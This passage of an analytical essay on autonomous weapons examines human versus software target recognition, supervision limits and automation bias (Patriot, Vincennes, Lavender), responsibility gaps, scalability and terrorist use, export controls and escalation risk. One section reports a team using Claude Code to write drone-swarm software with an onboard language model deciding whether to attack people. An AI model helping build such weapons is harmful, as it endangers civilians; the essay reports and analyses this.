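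A fair comparison would give pilots and software the same scenes, equally poor video and equally little time. Some of the pilots should be tired and under stress. The scenes would need realistic numbers of civilian objects, as well as decoys, people surrendering and conditions new to both the pilots and the software. Researchers would have to count wrongful attacks and missed targets separately, because a weapon that never fires makes no wrongful attacks but misses every target. They should also compare software alone with a pilot who uses the same software for suggestions, because that is the alternative an army actually has.

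The recognition tests described here don't compare machine error with human error. They score software against labels that people drew or checked without facing a deadline or an enemy, so the results don't measure human error. *Warfare* gives reasons for expecting machines to do better or worse, but no error rates for machines or people. The documented strikes in Libya and Ukraine can't provide the comparison either.

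Whether software recognizes targets better than people do may also depend on the task. Software could plausibly beat a tired pilot at finding a distinctive warship in an empty stretch of sea, and still do worse at telling a mortar team's pickup from a farmer's. Even a lower average error rate wouldn't be enough to show that the software is better if its errors came all at once. An army would also have to compare the worst days, and measuring rare shared failures takes far more trials than measuring an average.

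## What human control requires and who answers when software picks the target

Even if recognition software rarely made errors, people would still have to decide how much control to keep over an attack. Diplomats and campaigners discuss this as "meaningful human control", but they disagree about how much knowledge, time and power to intervene a person needs. They mostly ask that someone know the likely target and its surroundings, have time to judge whether to attack, be able to stop the attack, and be answerable for it afterwards.

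| Condition | Remotely piloted drone | Semi-autonomous drone | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the target and its surroundings | Live video almost until impact | Live video until lock-on, sometimes longer | A description of the target and older information about the area |
| Time to judge | From first sighting until shortly before impact | From first sighting until lock-on | Perhaps days before launch, but none for the particular object unless a supervisor is watching |
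| Power to stop the attack | While the link works | Certain only until lock-on | Until launch if there is no link; later if there is one |
| Being answerable | The pilot and whoever ordered the attack | The operator and whoever ordered the attack | Whoever activated the weapon, without having chosen the object |

The table shows what people have the chance to do, but they may not do it. A pilot with a poor video image may know little about the troop carrier on the screen. The conditions also depend on one another, since a stop button does little good if the person using it can't see that a bus has pulled up.

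### What changes after the last look

Every attack has a last moment at which a person looks at the scene. Suppose, for illustration, that something which ought to stop the attack, such as a bus arriving, happens at random about once an hour. The chance that it has happened at least once in the t minutes since the last look is

1 − e^(−t/60)

| Time since a person last looked | Chance that something relevant has happened |
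|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 15% |
| 1 hour | 63% |

A last-mile drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers its final 500 metres in roughly twenty seconds. Losing the link at that point adds little risk unless the road is very busy. The risk is greater for a weapon that searches for an hour. The model overstates it somewhat, because a bus that enters the area during the search may leave before the attack, but the planners' information about the area is still an hour old by then.

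When the link is lost, the commander no longer hears from the weapon, including what it has found, and can no longer act on news from elsewhere. If a scout drone shows a bus beside the carrier, friendly troops enter the search area, or the two sides agree to a ceasefire, the commander can only wait and hope that the weapon finds nothing.

Armies have long used weapons that they can't recall, such as artillery shells and long-range drones that may be out of contact for hours while flying to a fixed target like a refinery. But a shell lands soon after firing, and a person chose the refinery. An autonomous weapon without a communications link may strike long after launch, at a target that no person has looked at.

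### How supervision thins out

Keeping the link restores the power to stop an attack, but it doesn't guarantee the time to use it. If one supervisor receives 20 attack requests in 60 seconds, each gets 3 seconds. Suppose a proper check takes 10 seconds:

| Requests in 60 seconds | Seconds available for each | Requests left over if each check takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 14 |
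| 60 | 1 | 54 |

The default determines what happens to the 14 left over. If the drones need approval to attack, the army loses 14 chances, but if the supervisor only has a veto, all 14 attacks go ahead without anyone having checked them. Either arrangement might be publicly described as human supervision. The approval rule is safer, but it gives commanders a reason to press for 3-second checks.

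Research on teams of people and robots offers a rough estimate of how many machines one person can handle:

machines per person ≈ NT / IT + 1

Here NT is how long a machine can safely go without attention, and IT is how long each round of attention takes. A drone that needs 10 seconds of attention and can then be left for 50 gives an estimate of six. The estimate assumes that the drones need attention one at a time, but in a saturation attack they reach the target area together and need it at the same time.

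In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain tested how many missiles one person can supervise. They had 42 US Navy personnel monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the participants performed significantly worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance starts to suffer once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. At that limit, someone who needs 10 seconds to check each request can handle about four a minute, rather than the six that would fill the whole minute.

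This doesn't show that 12 is a safe number for drones, because the participants were assigning missiles to targets, not deciding whether a blurred shape is a troop carrier. Swarmer's tests with three people and up to 25 drones don't show that 25 is safe either, because planning routes for 25 drones takes less attention than approving 25 targets.

People also tend to accept what a machine tells them even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. These students noticed about 59% of the events the aid failed to flag, compared with about 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, although reliable instruments in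 front of them showed it was wrong.

The effect is large, though the participants were students in a laboratory rather than soldiers, and the aid presumably helped on the many occasions when it was right. Wood and colleagues list this effect among the concerns about software that recommends military targets, along with action bias, a preference for acting over waiting. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) adds that people who work with autonomous weapons may feel less responsible for the deaths.

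A supervisor with 3 seconds to decide can't look for contradicting evidence, so approving the software's suggestion is sensible if the software is usually right. Training supervisors to be more sceptical will therefore achieve little unless they also get more time and a second source of information.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries, American air-defence systems supervised by trained crews, shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

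The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not just the kind Iraq might have. The Tornado also gave no friendly reply when the battery queried it electronically, probably because its identification equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched.

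The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how commanders had tried to prevent another accident. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. Commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers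 to "ready", intending only that they prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire, and the interceptor's seeker found the F-18.

So the human control in the second case was a workaround, and it failed when it was needed because the officer exercising it either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee. The two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but they make up 18% of the 11 Patriot engagements Hawley counts. The two rates differ so much because enemy missiles were rare. The Board puts the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, and a system built for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to those conditions.

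Automation bias was one of many causes. The British investigators also list the rules of engagement, the flight routes and identification codes that nobody had loaded into the battery. The Patriot engaged all nine threatening missiles and none caused damage, and the Board judged its missile defence a substantial success. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado believed a missile was coming straight at them. If they had been right, waiting might have killed them, a danger that drone operators seldom face.

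Hawley's explanation is that people are bad at the job automation leaves them. They have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, then grasp a confusing situation within seconds. An Army general described this to his staff as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns. American policy already required "positive human control", but in his experience this often meant little more than having someone sit at the console. The Army has since taught crews to question the system, yet similar errors still occur in tests when events depart from the script.

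He thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm human operators who intervene too closely, so he considers a high level of automation justified in that case and doesn't conclude that people should approve every launch.

One form of human control did work. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific approval before firing, and they launched nothing more in that campaign. Commanders of drones without a communications link could likewise ground the rest of a fleet after a bad strike, if they learned of it, but they couldn't stop the drones already in the air.

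### Is a nominal check better than none?

Requiring human approval may protect nobody if a trained crew approves whatever the computer shows them. This is probably the most damaging objection to any rule that relies on approval, and there is evidence for it beyond the Patriot case.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain ordered the crew to fire. The US Navy's investigation put much of the blame on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

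Here the machine's data were right and the people misread them, nearly the reverse of what happened to the Tornado. The captain could have refused to fire, but he had only minutes to decide and the information that reached him was false. The case counts against the idea that a human decision is a safeguard in itself, and advocates of autonomy can fairly cite it as one where software might have done better.

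The more recent example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the claims in April 2024. In an excerpt in Longreads (2024), one source described himself and his colleagues as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally gave each target about 20 seconds, just enough to make sure the marked person was male. Fortune (2024) relays a reported accuracy of 90%, but the sources are unnamed and Fortune did not verify their accounts. According to The Conversation, another Israeli intelligence officer had earlier called human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza "not feasible at all".

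The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a response to The Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the IDF described its rules and the sources described their habits. An army can have a rule requiring an independent examination that officers complete in 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. But the accounts conflict on whether software proposed the people to kill. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes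 that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this finding is about the tools' inputs and doesn't establish how long anyone spent checking.

Lavender was not an autonomous weapon even by the sources' account, since people approved each strike. *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* makes this explicit, and it appeared in +972 Magazine, which published the original allegations. But at 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve 10,000 targets in about 56 hours, so it is reasonable to question how much human control the approvals added.

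Suppose software proposes 10,000 people as targets and 10% of them, or 1,000, are wrong. A hasty check that catches one error in five would leave 800 wrong targets, while a careful check that catches four in five would leave 200. The hasty check does some good, provided it looks at something relevant. Confirming that a target is male, for example, would not reveal that the software had mistaken one man for another.

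Weak human review can also do harm. If commanders accept 15,000 proposals instead of 10,000 because people review them, the hasty reviewers let through 1,200 wrong targets, more than the 1,000 that would have got through with the shorter list and no review. Nobody knows whether review has this effect in practice, but the possibility is a reason to count the errors reviewers catch before relying on review.

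A weak human check is valuable mainly because it can be strengthened, which isn't possible with an autonomous weapon that has no communications link. An officer who notices a pattern of mistakes can also refuse to continue. These advantages matter little in an army that never intends to use them.

### Control before launch

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that people can exercise control before the attack by limiting the area that a weapon searches, how long it searches and what it may attack. *Meaningful human command* (2023) develops this idea for weapons separated from their commander in time and place. It proposes that commanders issue directives in advance, so that the attack carries out their intention and they remain responsible for it. Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) likewise identifies human control over the decision to use the weapon as the critical issue for regulators.

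Limits can reduce the danger a great deal, because a smaller or emptier search area gives the software fewer civilian objects to mistake for targets. With the same 2% false-alarm rate as in the earlier recognition example, some invented cases look like this:

| Search area | Civilian objects | Expected wrong matches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km² of farmland, 5 vehicles per km² | 500 | 10 |
| 2 km² of the same farmland | 10 | 0.2 |
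| 100 km² of open sea with one fishing boat | 1 | 0.02 |

The first and last cases differ 500-fold because of the choice of place, with the same software in both. Searching for longer has much the same effect as searching a larger area, because new vehicles keep driving in.

Hawley learned from one of the Patriot's engineers that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly would have been at that altitude, and people would have tolerated a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Hawley thinks the automation suited that purpose, but it caused trouble when the Army used it at lower altitudes, where the sky was full of allied aircraft.

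Planning also meets one of the four conditions better than hurried supervision does. A team that spends two days choosing an area and a target profile exercises more judgement than a supervisor who has 3 seconds per request. A weapon with no link to its operator over an empty stretch of sea could be under better human control than a linked swarm that one exhausted person is watching over a town.

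But limits set before launch can only deal with what the planners foresaw. They can keep a weapon away from a town, but they can't call off an attack when a bus stops beside the carrier or the crew surrenders. A time limit ends the search, but it can't cancel a particular attack either. Tight limits also conflict with the best military reason for letting software choose targets, which is to find trucks whose position nobody knows. An army that can confine the search to a field with one truck in it can usually choose the truck itself. More useful autonomy is therefore likely to involve a larger area and a longer search.

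### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Limits set in advance at least identify people who made decisions, but philosophers have argued for almost two decades about whether it is fair to hold those people responsible for what the weapon does.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no mistake about what they are doing. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one here. His argument runs roughly as follows:

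1. An army can fight justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates are the programmers, the commander and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control, unless they were negligent.
4. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose its own target, because the orders influenced that choice without determining it.
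5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
6. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why, and that war crimes trials would be pointless without someone to blame. He accepts that some accidents are no one's fault, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame.

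For the third premise, Sparrow compares programmers to parents, whom we don't blame for what their children do after leaving home. If the manufacturer has warned buyers that the weapon may hit the wrong target, responsibility passes to those who use it anyway. For the fifth, he considers docking a robot's wages or destroying it, but doubts that either would be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that moved us. A robot that could suffer that way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk.

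Critics mostly attack the fourth premise. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that it is enough for moral blame that the commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. *Warfare* also considers the person who activated the weapon a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself. Armies already treat artillery this way, since the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that a shell may land off target.

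Sparrow anticipates the artillery comparison and accepts it for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He argues that it fails once a weapon makes real choices, because we would then blame officers for decisions that were not theirs. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act on their own without being fully responsible for what they do. Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), thinks this middle position is incoherent for machines, because a machine would be making genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

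The child soldier comparison may help Sparrow's critics more than it helps him. International law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15, and if a commander sent them into a village, few people would accept the excuse that he didn't control what they did there. He is to blame for sending them. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for releasing a dangerous weapon even if he didn't control which targets it selected.

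Current drones don't meet Sparrow's threshold. He had in mind machines with something like beliefs and values that they could revise on their own. A drone that compares camera images with a target profile has no reason of its own for attacking a truck, and Sparrow wrote that existing weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument is therefore a poor objection to the drones in Ukraine, though it could matter for later machines.

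A more ordinary gap in responsibility remains. A commander who launches a weapon into a crowded town after seeing poor test results is easy to blame. If the weapon passed its tests, had tight limits and then hit a bus for reasons nobody foresaw, there may be no one to blame except whoever accepted a small risk. The hard cases lie between these two, where a commander knew that some strikes would go wrong but not which ones or how many.

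Criminal law may not reach those cases. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to be prosecuted. He also objects that the CCW experts' text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* is more hopeful, noting that courts have long dealt with people who commit crimes through others and that legal scholars have begun to adapt those doctrines to autonomous weapons. A senior officer could also agree in advance to answer for whatever a weapon does. The relatives would then have someone to hold responsible, but the officer might be punished without having done anything wrong.

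Keeping a human supervisor doesn't remove the difficulty either. Sparrow noted that a pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe raises a version of the same problem, even though the pilot makes the final decision. In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and most people around them believed the system was reliable. The director was answerable in that he could be disciplined, but he had little chance to know what was happening. The people who bought the automatic mode, wrote the training and decided that crews should trust it had years to study it.

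## How removing the operator affects the scale of attacks and who can carry them out

Someone has to fly a remotely piloted drone or choose a semi-autonomous drone's target, so the number of simultaneous attacks depends partly on how many people are available. Autonomous weapons loosen that limit because they select their own targets. This might help armies that are short of pilots, but it might also help terrorists, or a ruler who suspects his soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd.

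### Russell's scalability argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known case that scale is the main danger. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Piloted weapons need people in proportion to the number in use at once.
2. Autonomous weapons need nobody after launch.
3. A small group can therefore launch as many as it can afford.
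4. The weapons will be cheap and easy to get in large numbers.
5. Enough of them will get past defences and find people to kill.
6. So a small group could kill on a scale that once took an army.

A million rifles need a million people to fire them, but weapons that select their own targets don't each need an operator, so one attacker can use many at once. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) uses "scalable" only for systems whose impact grows just by having more of them. Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, writes that such weapons could cause tens of thousands of casualties, and eventually millions. He told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that they could be as deadly as a hydrogen bomb and spread as widely as the AK-47, of which about 100 million are outside government hands.

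As the World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) points out, the claim that more accurate weapons would spare civilians assumes that the number and circumstances of killings stay the same. If software halved the civilian deaths per attack but armies made three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would rise by half.

### How many people an attack takes

The figures below are invented, except that the middle column borrows the ratio from Swarmer's tests, in which three people handled up to 25 drones. All three arrangements need one person to prepare and launch every 50 drones. The total is

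people = N/50 + N/k

where N is the number of drones in the air at once and k is the number that each operator can handle. For autonomous weapons, the second term disappears.

| Drones in the air at once | One pilot per drone | Crews of three with 25 drones each | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 people | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 140 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 1,400 | 200 |

Full autonomy cuts the staff needed for 10,000 drones by a factor of 51, but software that only flies the drones, while people choose the targets, already cuts it by a factor of about seven. Even with full autonomy, the staff needed grows in proportion to the number of drones, because someone has to unpack and launch them. If one person could launch 1,000 drones, ten people would be enough for 10,000, but that reduction would come from better launching equipment rather than from letting software pick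 targets.

A smaller group is also easier to hide, which may be the best reason to take Russell's argument seriously. If each member has an independent 1% chance of giving the plot away, a plot with 1,020 people will almost certainly leak. The chance of a leak falls to 18% with the 20 people needed for 1,000 autonomous drones, but is 87% with the 200 people needed for 10,000. Under this assumption, autonomy makes a secret attack feasible with 1,000 drones but not with 10,000.

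The first premise has two important exceptions. One pilot can fly many drones one after another, which suits an army in a long war, though a terrorist group may have only one day before the police arrive. Drones can also fly without individual pilots if someone decides in advance where they should go. Russell himself mentions corporate displays with more than 3,000 small drones under central control, none of which chooses a target. Letting software select targets therefore reduces the number of people needed mainly when the targets move or their locations are unknown.

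### What else limits a small group

Armed groups don't seem to have been short of pilots so far. Russell cites an attack on Russian bases in Syria that used 13 home-made drones. It would have needed at most 13 pilots, so something else probably limited the number of drones. Ukraine's security service had a state's money and engineers, and still needed 18 months to prepare its attack on Russian airbases with 117 drones.

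Money becomes a serious limit at the largest scales. At the earlier estimate of $1,500 for a front-line drone, 10,000 would cost $15 million and a million would cost $1.5 billion. Russell suggested to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that an autonomous weapon might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, which would bring the cost of a million down to £6 million. He means weapons a few centimetres across, built around special-purpose chips, and says a million would fit in one shipping container. In 2022, he thought an autonomous drone still had to be about 50 centimetres across. A million drones of that size, each in a box 15 centimetres high, would fill about 560 large containers.

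Each drone also needs an explosive charge, and police already watch for people who buy or make explosives in bulk. Breaking Defense points out that automating tanks doesn't make them small or cheap enough for terrorists to build in a garage. Russell agrees, but his warning is about small weapons that kill people.

He also conceded to the Lords committee that Islamic State could not have set up a factory producing millions of these weapons, and that a group converting civilian drones in small numbers would gain no particular advantage from autonomy. He fears that states will mass-produce the weapons and that arms dealers will sell them on. The fourth premise therefore depends mostly on what governments and manufacturers do.

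Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, doubts that part of the argument. In *Slaughterbots*, a short film Russell helped to make, terrorists get hold of tiny drones that fly at people's heads and explode. Scharre called the film "very much science fiction" in a 2017 essay, which his think tank excerpted (CNAS, 2017). He objected to four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks (Mind Matters, 2018).

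The first of these looks more plausible than it did in 2017. Russia alone claims to have made 1.5 million drones in a year. They are mostly larger than the ones in the film, and Russia built them for ordinary warfare, but armed groups could get some of them after the war. A last-mile drone may need only new software to choose its own targets. Scharre's doubts about large terrorist attacks have held up better. Ukraine has a huge drone industry, yet the test near Chasiv Yar involved only ten autonomous drones.

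Defences would also change after a first attack. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, Russell expects people to develop electromagnetic weapons or send up their own drones, but he is not confident that anything would stop millions of attackers. Most cities have little protection against even a few hundred drones. However, small drones have trouble getting through closed doors, and people who know the danger can go indoors, so an attack that relied on surprise would be hard to repeat.

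### How much autonomy adds for terrorists

Removing the operator adds very little to small attacks. Russell expects deaths in "atrocity" attacks to rise from tens to hundreds, whether the drones are piloted or autonomous. He told the House of Lords in 2023 that human pilots would be more effective at small scale for the foreseeable future.

Assassination is a partial exception. A piloted drone can already kill one person from a distance, but its radio link gives defenders something to jam and investigators something to trace. A drone that recognises a face by itself needs no link. (States could also use this to hide their part in an attack, a problem that belongs with escalation.)

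Autonomy adds most to attacks that target many individuals across a city at once, because a small group could not find enough pilots to carry them out. Even so, if one drone in ten killed one person, 10,000 drones would kill about 1,000 people. Such an attack would be horrifying, but it would kill far fewer people than a hydrogen bomb could. It would cost $15 million before explosives and transport.

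Unreliable target recognition is less of an obstacle to a group that wants to kill civilians than to an army that wants to obey the law, because the army has to worry about its software mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a self-driving car needs "eight 9s" of reliability, or 99.999999%, but that a weapon would typically have one nine, or 90%, "if that".

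### Consumer computers and export controls

The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone, a Jetson Orin, starts at $249, and its maker sells it to students and start-ups. Hindustan Times notes that a consumer board like this can let a drone decide for itself whether to attack if the software only has to look for one kind of object. Add-on modules that give an ordinary drone last-mile guidance are also cheap, though they don't select targets by themselves.

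Two international arrangements might have slowed the spread of autonomous drones, but according to Hindustan Times, neither covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which 35 governments follow, concentrates on a weapon's payload and range. Its strictest category starts at 500 kilograms carried over 300 kilometres, far beyond any small quadcopter. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 participating states, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses.

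That is probably too sweeping for software that a company writes specifically for a weapon, since Wassenaar's munitions list includes software specially designed for military equipment. The gap is wider for civilian software. A program that follows a cyclist for a film crew can also follow a soldier, and Wassenaar's dual-use controls exempt software that is already in the public domain. Adding such software to the list would not recall code that thousands of people have downloaded. Russell considers attempts to contain the software "probably futile" for this reason and would restrict the physical weapons instead.

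Hardware controls have limits too. Russia obtains Jetson Orin boards even though Nvidia says it doesn't sell them there, and an armed group would need far fewer than Russia does.

### Attack-drone software written with AI

People who can't download suitable software may now be able to write it with a chatbot's help. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, described a small team in Russia that had tried to build software for a swarm of explosive FPV drones. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the developers were probably freelancers with ties to a regional university. They started in mid-May 2026 and wrote and tested the code with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

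The team's design included coordination between the drones, guidance for the final approach and a small onboard language model that would decide whether to attack, observe or return. The software could select targets, including people, and detonate the explosive without human approval. The team trained a recognition program on Ukrainian combat footage, with separate "enemy" and "friendly" classes, and set it to spare Russian equipment.

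The developers tested the system in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm*, it is unclear whether any drone flew with it. They claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this and does not think the team was part of the Russian state.

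The case supports part of a broader claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) that one motivated person with AI might do what once took a team of experts. A handful of freelancers attempted work that a defence company would normally split among several departments. But Anthropic reports that the people in its weapons-development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it.

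Another case in the same report suggests that much work remains after the code is written. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers while developing a guided rocket. The cell test-fired one, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to both groups, but its safeguards did not stop either project at the outset, and the Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. The company's head of threat intelligence said that models were worse at improving drone software a year earlier, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In the company's own tests, models could do some military tasks that previously required scarce experts, according to *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional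 weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026). Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no overall figures, so it is unknown how often people misuse Claude in this way.

### Orders that soldiers might refuse

A ruler who wants to shoot protesters needs people willing to do it. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that robots without emotions would let a dictator attack his own people without fear that his troops would turn on him. Soldiers may refuse to fire because they recognise a relative in the crowd or fear what will happen to them if the government falls, and software has neither reason to refuse.

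Soldiers have sometimes helped prevent attacks by refusing orders, but other refusals have failed. In Moscow in August 1991, elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In Beijing two years earlier, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters. He went to prison, and other officers led his troops into the city, where they killed civilians.

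The Beijing case is a good reason not to overrate soldiers' refusal as a safeguard. Rulers can bring in troops from another region, hire mercenaries or build special units whose members depend on them. If one soldier in five refuses, the other four can still carry out the order. Refusal is most effective when it spreads or when commanders aren't sure how many others will join in, and both are more likely when an operation needs thousands of people.

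Autonomous weapons reduce the number of willing soldiers a government needs at home by replacing people, which is also why they help a small terrorist group. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a deliberately extreme scenario of war between states whose armies include tens of millions of AI-controlled drones. A government with such an army would also need very few willing soldiers at home.

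Software might also make persecution more selective. In The Standard's *AI risks*, Russell warns of weapons programmed to kill anyone who fits a description, such as being of a certain age, sex or ethnic group. Software can't reliably identify a person's religion or ethnicity from camera images, but a government prepared to kill people on that basis may not care about the mistakes.

Software could also refuse to carry out unlawful attacks. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who hopes machines will behave better than soldiers, has designed a program intended to block them. It might restrain a unit that breaks its government's rules, but not a government that can rewrite the program. Engineers and launch crews could refuse to take part or sabotage the weapons, but there would be fewer of them than there are soldiers in an infantry division, and many would never see a victim.

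Drones are also a poor substitute for police and soldiers in most of what a repressive state does. They can kill people in a square, but they can't search homes, guard prisoners or run a captured television station. A ruler still needs police and soldiers for those tasks, and a massacre may make them less willing to obey.

No documented autonomous attack was by a government against its own people, and piloted drones would already help a government make such an attack. It could choose 200 loyal pilots, who could attack 200 people at a time while watching each of them on a screen. On the staffing figures above, the same 200 people could launch 10,000 autonomous weapons at once without ever seeing whom they hit.

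## How autonomous weapons could start or widen a conflict

Inadvertent escalation means that a conflict starts or widens without any leader deciding it should. Autonomous weapons could cause it by attacking the wrong target during a crisis, by trading fire with an opponent's machines before leaders can intervene, or by doing something the other side misreads. They could also tempt leaders to start a war deliberately, because those leaders expect few of their own soldiers to die or fear losing valuable forces to a surprise attack.

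There is little direct evidence for or against any of this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) finds plausible arguments on both sides of the nuclear version of the question and no data that could settle it. Researchers mostly argue from Cold War history, a few incidents with piloted drones, and wargames, in which people play governments or commanders in an invented crisis.

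### A mistaken attack in a crisis

Suppose two rival navies keep autonomous drones near each other during a dispute over an island. For a mistake to start a war, the drones must be allowed to attack without human approval, and one of them must attack something it shouldn't. The victim's government must then respond with force, either because it believes the attack was deliberate or because it feels unable to ignore it.

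If every encounter carries the same independent chance p of a wrongful attack, the chance of at least one in n encounters is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An encounter here means any time a drone has the other side's ship or aircraft in view and is free to attack it. The figures below are illustrative, and the last column assumes that one in 20 wrongful attacks leads to retaliation.

| Human check | Chance of a wrongful attack per encounter | At least one in 1,000 encounters | At least one that leads to retaliation |
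|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 63% | 4.9% |
| Stops half of the errors | 0.05% | 39% | 2.5% |
| Stops nine in ten | 0.01% | 10% | 0.5% |

Two navies whose forces meet three times a day would reach 1,000 encounters in about eleven months, so even a seemingly tiny error rate can make an incident likely. The table includes the middle row because a hurried supervisor may catch far fewer than nine errors in ten. If the errors come from a fault that all the drones share, years may pass without an incident before several happen in one afternoon. The victim would find it much harder to accept such a cluster as an accident.

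Nuclear warning systems provide the best evidence that machines raise false alarms at dangerous moments. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) lists Cold War cases in which sunlight reflected off clouds, or training tapes loaded into a warning computer, looked like a nuclear attack. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction when his system showed incoming American missiles. In all these cases people double-checked and held back, which they had time to do because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. A drone without a link to its operator can act on a false alarm within seconds, and nobody will see the alarm until after the attack.

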